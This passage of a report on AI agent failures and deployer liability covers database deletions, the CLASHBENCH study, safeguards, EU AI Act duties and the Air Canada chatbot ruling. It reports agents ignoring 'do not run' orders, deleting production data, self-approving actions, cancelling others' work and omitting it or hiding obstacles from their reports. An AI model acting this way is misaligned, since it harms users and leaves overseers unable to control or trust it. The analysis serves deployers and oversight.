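By April 2026 Cursor had more specific notice. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly admitted to a critical bug in the mode meant to restrain the agent. Crane is a party to the dispute, and Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

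According to Crane, the day before the deletion Railway had promoted a new way to connect agents to its platform. A host that seeks customers who use agents should expect those agents to send mistaken deletion requests, and Railway already had a safeguard for mistaken clicks.

PocketOS has the best case for saying it did not know about the risk, since a small company cannot study every incident report. But it gave an agent access to a system that other businesses could not operate without, and a few minutes of searching would have turned up the Replit case.

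Later incidents have taken other forms. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious failures in a week, one of which lasted six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer in that case had followed bad advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Restricting the agent's permissions would not have prevented that incident, because a person made the change. The useful safeguards in such a case are up-to-date documents and review by a second person.

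### What 695 incidents show

Three well-known cases cannot show what is typical, so Wang and colleagues searched two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, with 3,754 records in total. They looked for agents by product name, tag and title, and checked 950 candidates against the linked news reports. They kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with the people who used or encountered it. Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot.

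Two of the researchers developed the categories from 200 randomly chosen incidents and revised them more than sixteen times. They then coded 139 incidents independently to measure their agreement. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure and 0.95 for the agent's autonomy. Autonomy was low if a person took part at each step and high if the agent acted on its own between check-ins.

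The study arrived at 12 types of failure, and one incident could involve several:

| Type of failure | Low-autonomy incidents | High-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| They can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| They can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| They can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
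| The agent goes beyond what the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| Someone notices, but too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| People can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| The agent's behavior drifts over time | 43 | 13 |
| Old permissions carry over into new activities | 16 | 28 |
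| People come to depend on the agent | 49 | 5 |

People noticed the failure too late in 22 percent of the high-autonomy incidents and 1 percent of the others, the sharpest contrast between the two groups. This follows partly from the definitions, since a person who takes part at every step has more chances to intervene. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of such differences, because the counts depend on what the press chose to cover.

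Their main conclusion is that people's ability to see, stop and undo an agent's failures depends on how the agent is deployed as well as on the model. In one of their examples, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. If the agent had only been able to report prices, it could not have bought the eggs, even if the model misunderstood the request.

The conclusion is sensible, but the study does not isolate the effect of deployment. It compares different products in different incidents, and the high-autonomy ones are mostly recent. The Replit case supports the conclusion better in one respect, because the change Replit made afterward, separating the databases, did not depend on a better model. With that change in place, the same mistake would have destroyed test data instead of production data.

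### The limits of press reports

Both collections depend on news coverage, which favors severe outcomes, consumer products and events reported in English. A company that catches an agent's mistake internally has little reason to announce it. The search also missed some incidents in the collections. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records they had not retrieved and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 in all. None of the 23 required a new category.

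Incident records can also preserve early accounts that are wrong or incomplete. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) similarly lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. Wang and colleagues themselves describe the Kiro outage without mentioning Amazon's denial. A deployer can rely on such records to show that a kind of failure happens, but should look for later reports before relying on what they say about the damage or who was to blame.

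The two collections also omit the facts a deployer would most like to know: how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether anyone had to approve those actions, and whether anyone could reverse them. A company can easily record all four when its own agent fails.

### Agents that push other work aside

The PocketOS agent wrote afterward that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but the mistake is plausible. Other agents do damage without making that kind of mistake, by removing something they have identified as an obstacle.

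Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) staged 268 such conflicts in *CLASHBENCH*. In each, one task was already using something the agent needed for another, such as disk space, a locked file or a meeting room. The agent was technically able to stop the first task but had no information about whether it was allowed to. A careful agent would look for a way to do both tasks and, if there was none, explain the conflict and let the user decide.

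Researchers tested 17 models in up to three harnesses (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode). In 44.5 percent of runs, the agent completed its task and the other task failed. In one run, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for eight people. A recurring team meeting had the only suitable room, so the model canceled the meeting, booked the room and reported only that the booking was complete.

Agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7 percent of runs, and in 68.5 percent of those runs they deliberately interfered with the other task. When they did not explicitly recognize it, they interfered in 36.1 percent of runs. Teaching agents to spot conflicts is therefore not enough to prevent interference. Of the agents that reported a conflict to the user, 65.6 percent interfered before the user could decide what to do, and 19.4 percent stopped and left the decision to the user.

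When the same model faced the same conflict in two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, its decision on whether to interfere differed in 17.9 percent of comparisons. In one, the agent refused to end another program in Claude Code but ended it in OpenCode. Some of these differences are probably chance, because most combinations had only one run. Across all cases, the two harnesses' average rates of interference differed by only 1.5 percentage points. A deployer that changes its harness should therefore retest the particular conflicts it cares about, because behavior in any of them could change even if the average barely does.

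Instructions helped a little. When Xie and colleagues added a sentence saying that the environment was shared and asking the agent to avoid affecting existing work, deliberate interference fell by 6.9 points, to 49.9 percent, and cases in which the agent succeeded while the other task failed fell by 5.9 points, to 38.2 percent. A different sentence, authorizing the agent to stop local processes if necessary, raised interference by 7.7 points. The increase is not in itself misconduct, since the agents now had permission, but its small size is more worrying because it means that agents without permission behaved much like agents that had it.

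When agents deliberately displaced another task and completed their own, 31.9 percent of their final reports mentioned neither the conflict nor what they had done about it. The sentence asking them to protect existing work barely changed this rate. A deployer that relies on an agent's summary would miss nearly a third of these cases, so it needs a log that the agent does not write.

Xie and colleagues found that agents from many developers will take what they need if they have the power to, and that a polite request stops only some of them. Every test had a conflict built into it, so the figures do not measure how often agents disrupt other work in ordinary use. Another model judged whether interference was deliberate, but a manual check of 50 cases found its judgments 98 percent accurate.

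### Access, test systems and backups

Four measures would have prevented most of the damage in these incidents, and all of them rank above instructions in the hierarchy of controls.

The first is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and only until the task ends. This is hard because a coding agent often runs under the engineer's own account and can read and do whatever the engineer can. The deployer has to give the agent its own account or confine it to a container, a closed-off part of the computer that holds only the files the agent needs. The agent will then get stuck more often, and someone will have to grant it more access. This delays work, but the deployer also learns from each request what the agent is trying to reach.

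A separate test system lets the agent make mistakes on data that nobody needs. PocketOS's agent was working in one when the trouble began, but the separation failed because the agent could reach a token that worked on the live system. A deployer should list every credential that the agent could find from the test system, including those in old files, and test whether each one gives access to live data.

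Backups limit the damage when the other measures fail, but only if they are independent. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete them, and at least one copy should be with a different company or under a different account. Someone also has to practice restoring them. Lemkin nearly gave up on his data because the agent told him recovery was impossible, and he told Fortune he would now challenge such a claim. Even a good backup is missing whatever changed after it was made, which can be a full day of bookings if backups run nightly.

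A delay before deletion does not have this gap, but it works only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. If PocketOS had been closed for the weekend, a 48-hour delay starting on Friday afternoon would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before anyone was back at work.

### Approvals that people will read

The fourth measure is to require a person's approval before the agent does anything irreversible. One objection is that people approve without reading. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 software developers in which 96 percent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48 percent always checked it before committing it. The company behind the survey sells code-checking tools, and checking code is not the same as approving an action. But Anthropic's figures on experienced users, who often let every action through automatically, also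 support the objection. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that approval steps can become a formality.

The objection is a good argument against requiring approval for every action. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, one of which is irreversible. Reading every request for 15 seconds would take 50 minutes, and the engineer would soon learn that nearly all of them are harmless. If only the irreversible action needs approval, the engineer can spend five minutes on it and still save 45 minutes. None of these studies tested whether people read rare requests more carefully, so a deployer should test this by occasionally inserting a request that the reviewer should reject.

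Making more actions reversible also reduces the number that need approval. Once Railway delays every deletion, an engineer has less need to approve each one in advance and can focus on actions that skip the delay. But some agents take irreversible actions all day. An agent that sends 500 emails to customers cannot wait for a person to approve each one, so its deployer has to rely on limits, such as a list of permitted recipients and a cap on refunds.

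The agent must not be able to give the approval itself, as the one at the Cincinnati lab did. Kiro reportedly did something similar by acting with an engineer's authority. Database tools have begun to enforce human approval in software. Prisma, which makes one, says its program now blocks the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a human approves them. An undetected agent would presumably get through, so restricted credentials are still necessary.

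The wording of the request matters as much as who answers it. The PocketOS agent apparently mistook the live volume for a staging volume. If it had asked permission to delete a staging volume, Crane might well have agreed. Agents in the tests by Xie and colleagues likewise described deleting a live lock file as clearing it to "try again". The request should therefore come from the system that holds the data and include the facts it has on record, such as that the volume belongs to production, that a running service is using it and that its backups will be deleted too. Crane proposes that the person approving the deletion should also have to type the volume's name. At PocketOS, that person would have had to type the live volume's name during a task that was supposed to involve only staging.

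## Developers' instructions and the EU duty to follow them

Developers now publish many of their models' known weaknesses, often with a suggested fix. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, may delete files or take other actions that are hard to reverse unless the deployer gives it guidance. Anthropic supplies a sample instruction that tells the model to ask before destructive operations and never to use them as a shortcut around an obstacle. The PocketOS agent took roughly that kind of shortcut. The page is undated, so PocketOS may not have had access to this warning before April 2026, but anyone who deploys the model now can read it.

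In most cases, regulation does not require deployers to follow a supplier's advice. For some uses, EU law will require them to follow the supplier's instructions from December 2027.

### Prompting guides and system cards

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes behaviors the company has seen in its newest models, Astra and Sol, and offers prompts to offset each one. Most of the behaviors concern style. On long tasks, for example, a model may carry shorthand from its reasoning into its final answer, so OpenAI supplies an instruction to write that answer for someone who has read nothing earlier. When a user's intent is unclear, Astra may also propose a next step and wait for confirmation instead of finishing the job, a behavior that matters more for safety than the stylistic ones.

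Anthropic publishes a separate guide for most of its current models. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* opens with 16 symptoms a deployer might notice, each linked to a fix. One is that compaction summaries drop constraints, decisions or exact details. Summer Yue thought this had happened to her instruction about her inbox. The fix is a summarizing prompt that asks for every constraint "stated exactly". A deployer can test the fix by compacting a session and checking that the constraints are in the summary.

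These guides are short, easy to find and specific about remedies, but they seldom give numbers. Anthropic reports that one instruction made unrequested additions to code "drop substantially", but doesn't give the rates before and after.

The guides also omit weaknesses that the same company reports elsewhere. When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a long document on its safety tests. According to the highlights of OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, reproduced in Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. Anyone who relies on an agent's report that a task is done needs to know this, but OpenAI does not mention it in the prompting guide. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page titled "Blocker Deception", but it is one of at least 20 pages, and few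 small businesses will read that far.

System cards can be precise about some risks and vague about others. The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data or make unauthorized transactions. A deployer cannot tell whether to expect one such action in a hundred tasks or in a million from that comparison alone. The card does give rates for attacks in which outside content contains malicious instructions, with resistance rising from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. Anthropic is similarly brief about the Claude models it released in June 2026, saying in the summary of its tests that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions".

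The cards also change after publication. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and revised it on three later dates that month. The company corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test and added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A deployer that read the card only on the day of release would have missed both changes.

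How much of this a deployer should have read depends on what its system can do. Any business that builds on a model can reasonably be expected to read the prompting guide, which takes less than an hour. A business whose agent can access money or customer records should also read the overview of the system card. Only firms that sell AI products to others can fairly be expected to read more, because they can spread the work of reading over all their customers.

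### Fixes that feed another weakness

If a model stops too early, OpenAI recommends prompting it to take the next step itself if it has authorization. Another version of the prompt calls for a "bias towards action" and instructs the model not to second-guess itself. These prompts also make the model act on more assumptions, because it has to guess when it cannot wait for an answer. OpenAI therefore makes an exception for irreversible or destructive actions, before which the model should still stop.

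Anthropic acknowledges the trade-off. Its prompt for the same fault in Fable 5.1 begins by telling the model that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions. Anthropic says that this sentence produces much of the effect, but that the prompt can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. It advises deployers to check the balance on their own tasks. The extra rule violations in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* are a separate reason for concern, though that paper used different prompts and models.

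An exception for irreversible actions works only if the model recognizes them. The PocketOS agent apparently mistook the volume it deleted for a test volume. Reversible work can also have lasting effects once somebody relies on it. For example, an agent might assume that a budget is in dollars when it is in euros, and the board might approve a purchase based on the agent's forecast. The agent could correct the forecast at any time, but the company may be unable to cancel the purchase. In its prompts, OpenAI asks the model to state its assumptions, which helps if the board reads them. A deployer should also name the decisions that always need an answer from a person, as OpenAI recommends.

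Retraining can overcorrect too. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 model is markedly less sycophantic, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. An instruction against flattery that a deployer wrote for an older model may make the new one needlessly discouraging.

Remedies can also conflict. Anthropic recommends a block of instructions for agents that handle payments or account numbers. Among other things, it forbids Claude to send a payment even when a person has approved it. Some companies have a payment tool that holds each request until a person approves it. Claude has to call that tool before anyone can see the request, but the block forbids the call, so no payments go out. Anthropic explains how to adapt the setup, for example by adding a separate tool that only queues payments. It warns that the block "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and advises having a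 person approve every call to a tool that can move money.

### Remedies that expire

OpenAI told deployers in *Using GPT-5.5* to treat the model as a new family, not a drop-in replacement for its predecessors. It advised them to start with the smallest prompt that does the job and avoid carrying over every old instruction. Older prompts often spelled out each step because earlier models needed the help, but with GPT-5.5 the extra steps could make answers mechanical.

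Some instructions written to correct older models now cause the opposite fault in newer ones. Certain earlier Claude models reported on their progress so often that deployers told them to save their findings for the end. Fable 5.1 writes few updates by default, so the same instruction can leave users without an update for minutes. Deployers once wrote "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" for models that underused their tools, and Opus 4.6 may respond by overusing them. Opus 5 checks its own work unprompted, so an old instruction to verify its work makes it check too much, which wastes time and money.

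Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company cut more than 80 percent of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measured loss on its coding evaluations. This is good evidence that much of the old text was unnecessary for writing code. It is weaker evidence that the restrictions were unnecessary, because an agent can pass a coding test while changing files it was told to leave alone.

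Rewriting a prompt from scratch can remove restrictions that the deployer still needs. Old prompts mix working advice with restrictions on what the model may do. A better model may not need the advice, but the restrictions come from the business and still apply. A clinic, for example, needs its patients' consent however good its scheduling assistant becomes. OpenAI's guidance is compatible with keeping such restrictions, since it reserves words such as "never" for true invariants, including safety rules. But nobody may remember which restrictions someone added after an accident. A deployer should record the reason for each restriction when adding it, so that whoever later rewrites the prompt knows what each one protects.

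### Whether a new model requires new tests

A deployer that changes its model should retest the safeguards that other people depend on. When Anthropic's guidance names a model for a technique, deployers are told to treat the technique as measured on that model and to test it before using it on another. OpenAI's advice on GPT-5.5 implies the same. Given these notices, a company that swaps models without testing can hardly claim that it had no reason to expect a change.

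The change may also be hard to see. OpenAI's programming interface has a field for standing instructions, and starting with GPT-6.2, the software places those instructions after the rest of the input. Laddha and colleagues found that the order of conflicting instructions strongly affects which one a model follows, though they tested other models. So a deployer that edits only the model's name in its code may also change which of its rules the model follows when they conflict.

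The main objection to retesting safeguards after each model upgrade is cost, since developers release new models every few months and many upgrades cause no trouble. Anthropic says that prompts written for Fable 5 should perform well on Fable 5.1 without changes. But a deployer that has tested its safeguards once already has the tests, and rerunning them takes mostly computing time. If an agent passes 150 runs of a test without a failure, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 2 percent, because an agent that failed 2 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 150 (0.98¹⁵⁰). A company whose agent issues refunds needs this kind of testing, but a shop that uses a chatbot to draft newsletters does not.

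Keeping the old model only postpones the work, because developers withdraw models, as Anthropic has done with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. A model may also change under the same name. OpenAI notes in the GPT-6 Astra card that its comparison figures may reflect later versions of models it had already launched. Deployers should therefore repeat their most important tests on a schedule as well as after switching models.

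### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and when

The main duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or grading students. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU safety law regulates, such as some medical devices.

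The rules for listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were not ready. The regulation entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, for listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry.

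Several other parts of the Act already apply:

- Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations.
- Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
- Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Until this year's amendment they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.
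- The Act's bans on certain practices began in February 2025, and two more took effect on December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

The new bans cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures, even if it built the system for something else. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to produce such material. According to the preamble to the European Union amendment, a deployer may use a system for lawful ends even if the provider neglected its safeguards. It makes sense to put this duty on providers because they can filter output for every customer at once. The Act requires more of deployers when a system is high-risk.

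Most of the systems in this report's cases probably fall outside the high-risk class. They include general chatbots, coding agents, an agent that sorts personal email and the assistant that reviews managers' investment plans. The clinic's scheduling assistant comes closer, because Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage. A deployer can make a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. A company that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants does this, and under Article 25 it may take on all the duties of a provider.

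### What providers must find and disclose

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider has to:

1. identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
2. estimate those risks, including under "reasonably foreseeable misuse";
3. take account of what it learns after the system is on the market;
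4. adopt measures against the risks it has found.

The measures have an order of priority, much like the one in ISO 12100 for machines. The provider must first remove or reduce a risk through design "in as far as technically feasible", then add controls for any risk that remains, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

Article 13 sets out what goes into the manual, which the Act calls the "instructions for use". They must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy and the human oversight it needs. They must also cover "any known or foreseeable circumstance" that may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights during intended use or foreseeable misuse. A weakness with a known trigger fits that description well if it can cause such harm.

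The instructions for use of a recruitment tool would normally come from its provider, the firm that builds and sells the tool, and not from a prompting guide by OpenAI or Anthropic. The provider should read the model developer's guide and system card, work out which weaknesses matter for recruitment, test for them in its own product and put the results in its instructions. Model developers have a duty to inform firms that build on their models, partly so that providers can do this.

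### What deployers must do

Article 26 contains the deployer's duties. The most relevant are these:

- **Instructions.** Take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the system in accordance with the instructions for use.
- **Oversight.** Assign it to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them.
- **Input.** Where the deployer controls the input data, make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
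- **Monitoring.** Watch how the system works on the basis of the instructions, and pass relevant findings to the provider.
- **Suspension.** On finding "reason to consider" that use in accordance with the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, tell the provider and the authorities "without undue delay" and suspend use.
- **Records and notice.** Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when a listed system helps make decisions about them.

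The fine for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

A risk triggers suspension only if it exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, a test that comes from general product law. An occasional odd ranking would not meet this test.

### A screening tool that favors praised candidates

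In this invented example, a recruiter uses a tool that scores job applications. The hiring manager can attach comments, and the provider's tests have shown that the tool scores a candidate higher when the manager has praised them, even if the application is otherwise the same. The tool falls under Annex III and is being used after December 2, 2027.

Suppose first that the instructions describe the weakness and tell users to remove managers' comments before scoring. The recruiter must then take measures to ensure the comments are removed. A memo to staff would be an organizational measure, but hiding the comment field until the tool has produced its scores would work better and probably require only a small software change. The person who oversees the tool must understand the problem and have the authority to overrule a ranking. The recruiter should also score a sample of applications with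 and without comments, to check that no praise reaches the tool another way, such as through a referral letter.

If the developer's instructions only warn that praise may raise scores, without telling the recruiter to do anything, the recruiter's duty is less certain. But Article 26 also requires relevant input data, and the recruiter controls whether the comments go in. Since the developer has identified the comments as a source of error, leaving them in would be hard to defend.

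If the instructions do not mention praise and the effect threatens candidates' rights, the provider has probably broken Article 13, because its own tests revealed the effect. The recruiter can follow such instructions fully and still produce skewed shortlists, but it must act once it has reason to think the skew creates a risk of the relevant kind.

Favoring praised candidates is unfair. Unfairness alone may not threaten a fundamental right, but discrimination does, and favoring praised candidates can lead to it. Suppose men and women apply with equally good records, and managers praise 40 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women. The tool shortlists half of the praised candidates and a fifth of the rest. It will shortlist 32 percent of the men (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2) and 23 percent of the women (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2). The managers' bias produces this nine-point gap even though the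 tool applies the same rates to both sexes.

Figures like these would give the recruiter strong reason to notify the provider and the authority and to suspend the tool. The table compares the two situations.

| Duty | Instructions say to remove comments | Instructions do not mention comments |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Remove the comments | Nothing about comments to follow |
| Control the input | Remove the comments | Arguably remove them once the recruiter knows their effect |
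| Monitor | Check that removal works | Look for skewed results, with less guidance on where |
| Notify and suspend | If a serious risk remains after removal | If the recruiter has reason to suspect a serious risk |

The duty to suspend concerns use *in accordance with the instructions*, and the instructions still allow comments. The cautious course is therefore to suspend the whole tool, even though removing the comments would probably fix the fault. The recruiter would then report the problem, remove the comments, confirm with a test that the gap has closed, and only then start using the tool again. If the instructions require comments, the recruiter should get the provider's written agreement before leaving them out.

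The recruiter would need sensitive personal data to find such a gap by ethnic origin. The 2026 amendment extends to deployers a legal basis for processing this data to detect bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. Lawmakers extended it partly because, according to the preamble, bias can come from what deployers do as well as from the system. The managers' comments are an example of bias that comes from the deployer.

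### Weaknesses missing from the instructions

The recruiter might learn of the problem from a news report, a system card or a researcher's test of a similar tool, but Article 26 does not explicitly require it to look for such sources. The article bases the monitoring duty on the instructions, so a deployer is less likely to monitor a weakness that the provider left out of them. A recruiter could therefore formally comply while a published weakness continues to affect its candidates.

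The duty to suspend narrows this gap, because the "reason to consider" can come from sources other than the provider. A published test of the same tool would surely count. Research showing that language models in general favor whatever the user favors is a weaker reason, but it is enough to justify a few hours of testing. The duty covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it does not help where the harm is only financial, such as bad investment advice.

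According to recital 93 in the Act's preamble, deployers are "best placed to understand" how a system will be used in practice, and can therefore identify significant risks that nobody foresaw during development. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. This one supports reading Article 26 as requiring more than following the instructions. Article 26 also leaves a deployer's other legal obligations intact, so following the instructions is not a general defense if someone sues for damage.

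Deployers can fairly argue that they have no duty to search the literature, because the Act gives the job of finding weaknesses to providers and a ten-person recruitment firm cannot follow the research on every model inside its software. That argument does not excuse a firm that has already read of the weakness, or whose own records show the gap between men and women. Such a firm has what it needs to run a test, and only it has the managers' comments.

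A firm may be tempted not to test its tool, because it might find a reason to suspend a tool it could otherwise keep using. Regulators could reduce this temptation by being lenient with firms that report problems promptly and by asking, after a complaint, what a firm would have found in an ordinary check of its own shortlists.

Under Article 111 of the 2024 text, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. This may delay the adoption of better tools. A recruiter could keep using an old screening tool with known weaknesses for years without taking on the duties in Article 26, while a competitor that switches to an improved version would take on all of them.

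## Negligence: Air Canada's chatbot and foreseeable error

People harmed by an AI system that falls outside the EU's high-risk rules can still sue its deployer for carelessness. In common-law countries such as Canada, the United States and Singapore, they usually claim negligence. One of the best-known negligence rulings about a chatbot concerns a pair of Air Canada tickets.

### The bereavement fare

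Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people traveling after a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the same website where Air Canada stated that passengers could not claim the rate after traveling.

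Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for just over C$1,600 and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused it. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline never explained this argument. The tribunal took it to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Popular accounts often report this interpretation as the airline's own claim. The tribunal held that the chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for all the information there.

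The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another.

Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but did not supply the relevant part. The tribunal therefore did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

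### What a claimant has to prove

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that covers careless false statements. The table shows how the tribunal's findings fit the four basic elements of negligence.

| Element | What the claimant must show | In Moffatt's case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant had to take care toward the claimant | Moffatt was a customer of the airline |
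| Breach | The defendant was less careful than a reasonable person or business would have been | The chatbot's answer was misleading, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate |
| Causation | The carelessness led to the loss | Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and would not have flown at the last minute for full fare |
| Damage | There was a real loss | Moffatt paid $650.88 more than the reduced fares would have cost |

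The finding of breach has the least support. The tribunal had no evidence of how Air Canada tested or updated its chatbot, and inferred carelessness almost directly from the false answer. A deployer that could show regular testing might have done better.

Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it was. The conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answer may have been a script written by someone at the airline. An employee can find an error in a script by reading it once, but a language model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, so its deployer has to sample many answers to find out how often it is wrong.

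The tribunal also made no finding that Air Canada knew of the error before Moffatt relied on it, and Moffatt won without proving that it did. The airline did know after the employee's email in February 2023, so a later passenger who received the same answer would have had a stronger case.

### How far the ruling reaches

Moffatt represented himself, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case on written submissions. Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as a quasi-judicial body for claims of up to $5,000. Courts need not follow its reasoning and can review its decisions. In *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025), for example, the B.C. Supreme Court considered a request to review another of the tribunal's airline rulings. National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication,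 predicted that the rules on AI and corporate liability "probably won't be written in small claims court".

In the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the technology lawyer Sookman (2024) nevertheless describes the ruling as an incremental development from earlier cases about people's liability for their pre-programmed tools. The lawyers Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) also started from the ruling in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* when considering how South African law would treat a chatbot's misleading statements.

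The Regional Court of Munich reached a similar result in a different kind of case on June 9, 2026, when it held Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that the summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected that defense and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

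The publishers had not asked Google's AI anything, so the Munich ruling protects people described in a system's output as well as its users. But because Google was both developer and deployer, the court did not have to divide responsibility between two companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, notes that the decision could affect every AI answer engine if it holds.

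### Which harms are foreseeable

Negligence law generally makes people pay only for harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), which reports the discussions of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, separates three things a company might foresee:

- **The risk of harm.** A company owes someone a duty of care only if it could foresee that carelessness might harm them.
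- **The type of harm.** A company pays only for foreseeable types, such as financial loss or physical injury.
- **The manner of harm.** The exact way in which the harm happened generally does not have to be foreseeable.

The paper's example is a trading agent that loses money by stealing from other users' accounts. Its deployer may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee financial losses, if only from bad trades. Likewise, an airline need not predict that its chatbot will invent a 90-day refund window. It is enough that a customer could foreseeably lose money by relying on a false answer about fares.

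A deployer's knowledge of a weakness helps a claimant because it makes it harder for the deployer to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. It also raises the level of care that is reasonable, since a business that knows an error is likely should do more to prevent it.

Some of the Singapore lawyers went further, suggesting that because everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, anyone who deploys one could be said to have foreseen and accepted the risk of surprises. That argument is too broad, since it would make almost any harm foreseeable. A documented weakness is a better basis for liability because the deployer can know what to expect and under which conditions.

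Deciding whose knowledge counts is harder. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case, a technical fault led two trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. One side could cancel the trades only if the other had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, while a dissenting judge asked what a reasonable trader would have thought of the trades. No programmer writes a language model's individual answers, so IMDA considers it unsettled whether the majority's approach works for AI agents. For a known weakness, it is more useful to ask what the people who set up and ran the system had read, seen in its logs or heard in complaints.

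### What a published error rate can prove

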